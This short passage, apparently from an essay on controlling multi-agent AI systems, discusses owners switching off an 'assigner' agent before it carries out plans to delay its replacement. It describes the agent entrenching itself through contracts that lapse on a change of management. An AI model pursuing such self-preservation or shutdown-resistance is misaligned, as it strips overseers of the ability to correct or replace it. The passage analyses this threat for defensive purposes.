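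The owners still have one practical advantage over people who face a single agent: they can switch off the assigner first. Without it, nothing would carry out a plan to delay the new forecaster. They have to do this before the assigner carries out an earlier plan that makes it expensive to switch off, for example by having the system sign contracts that lapse when its management changes.
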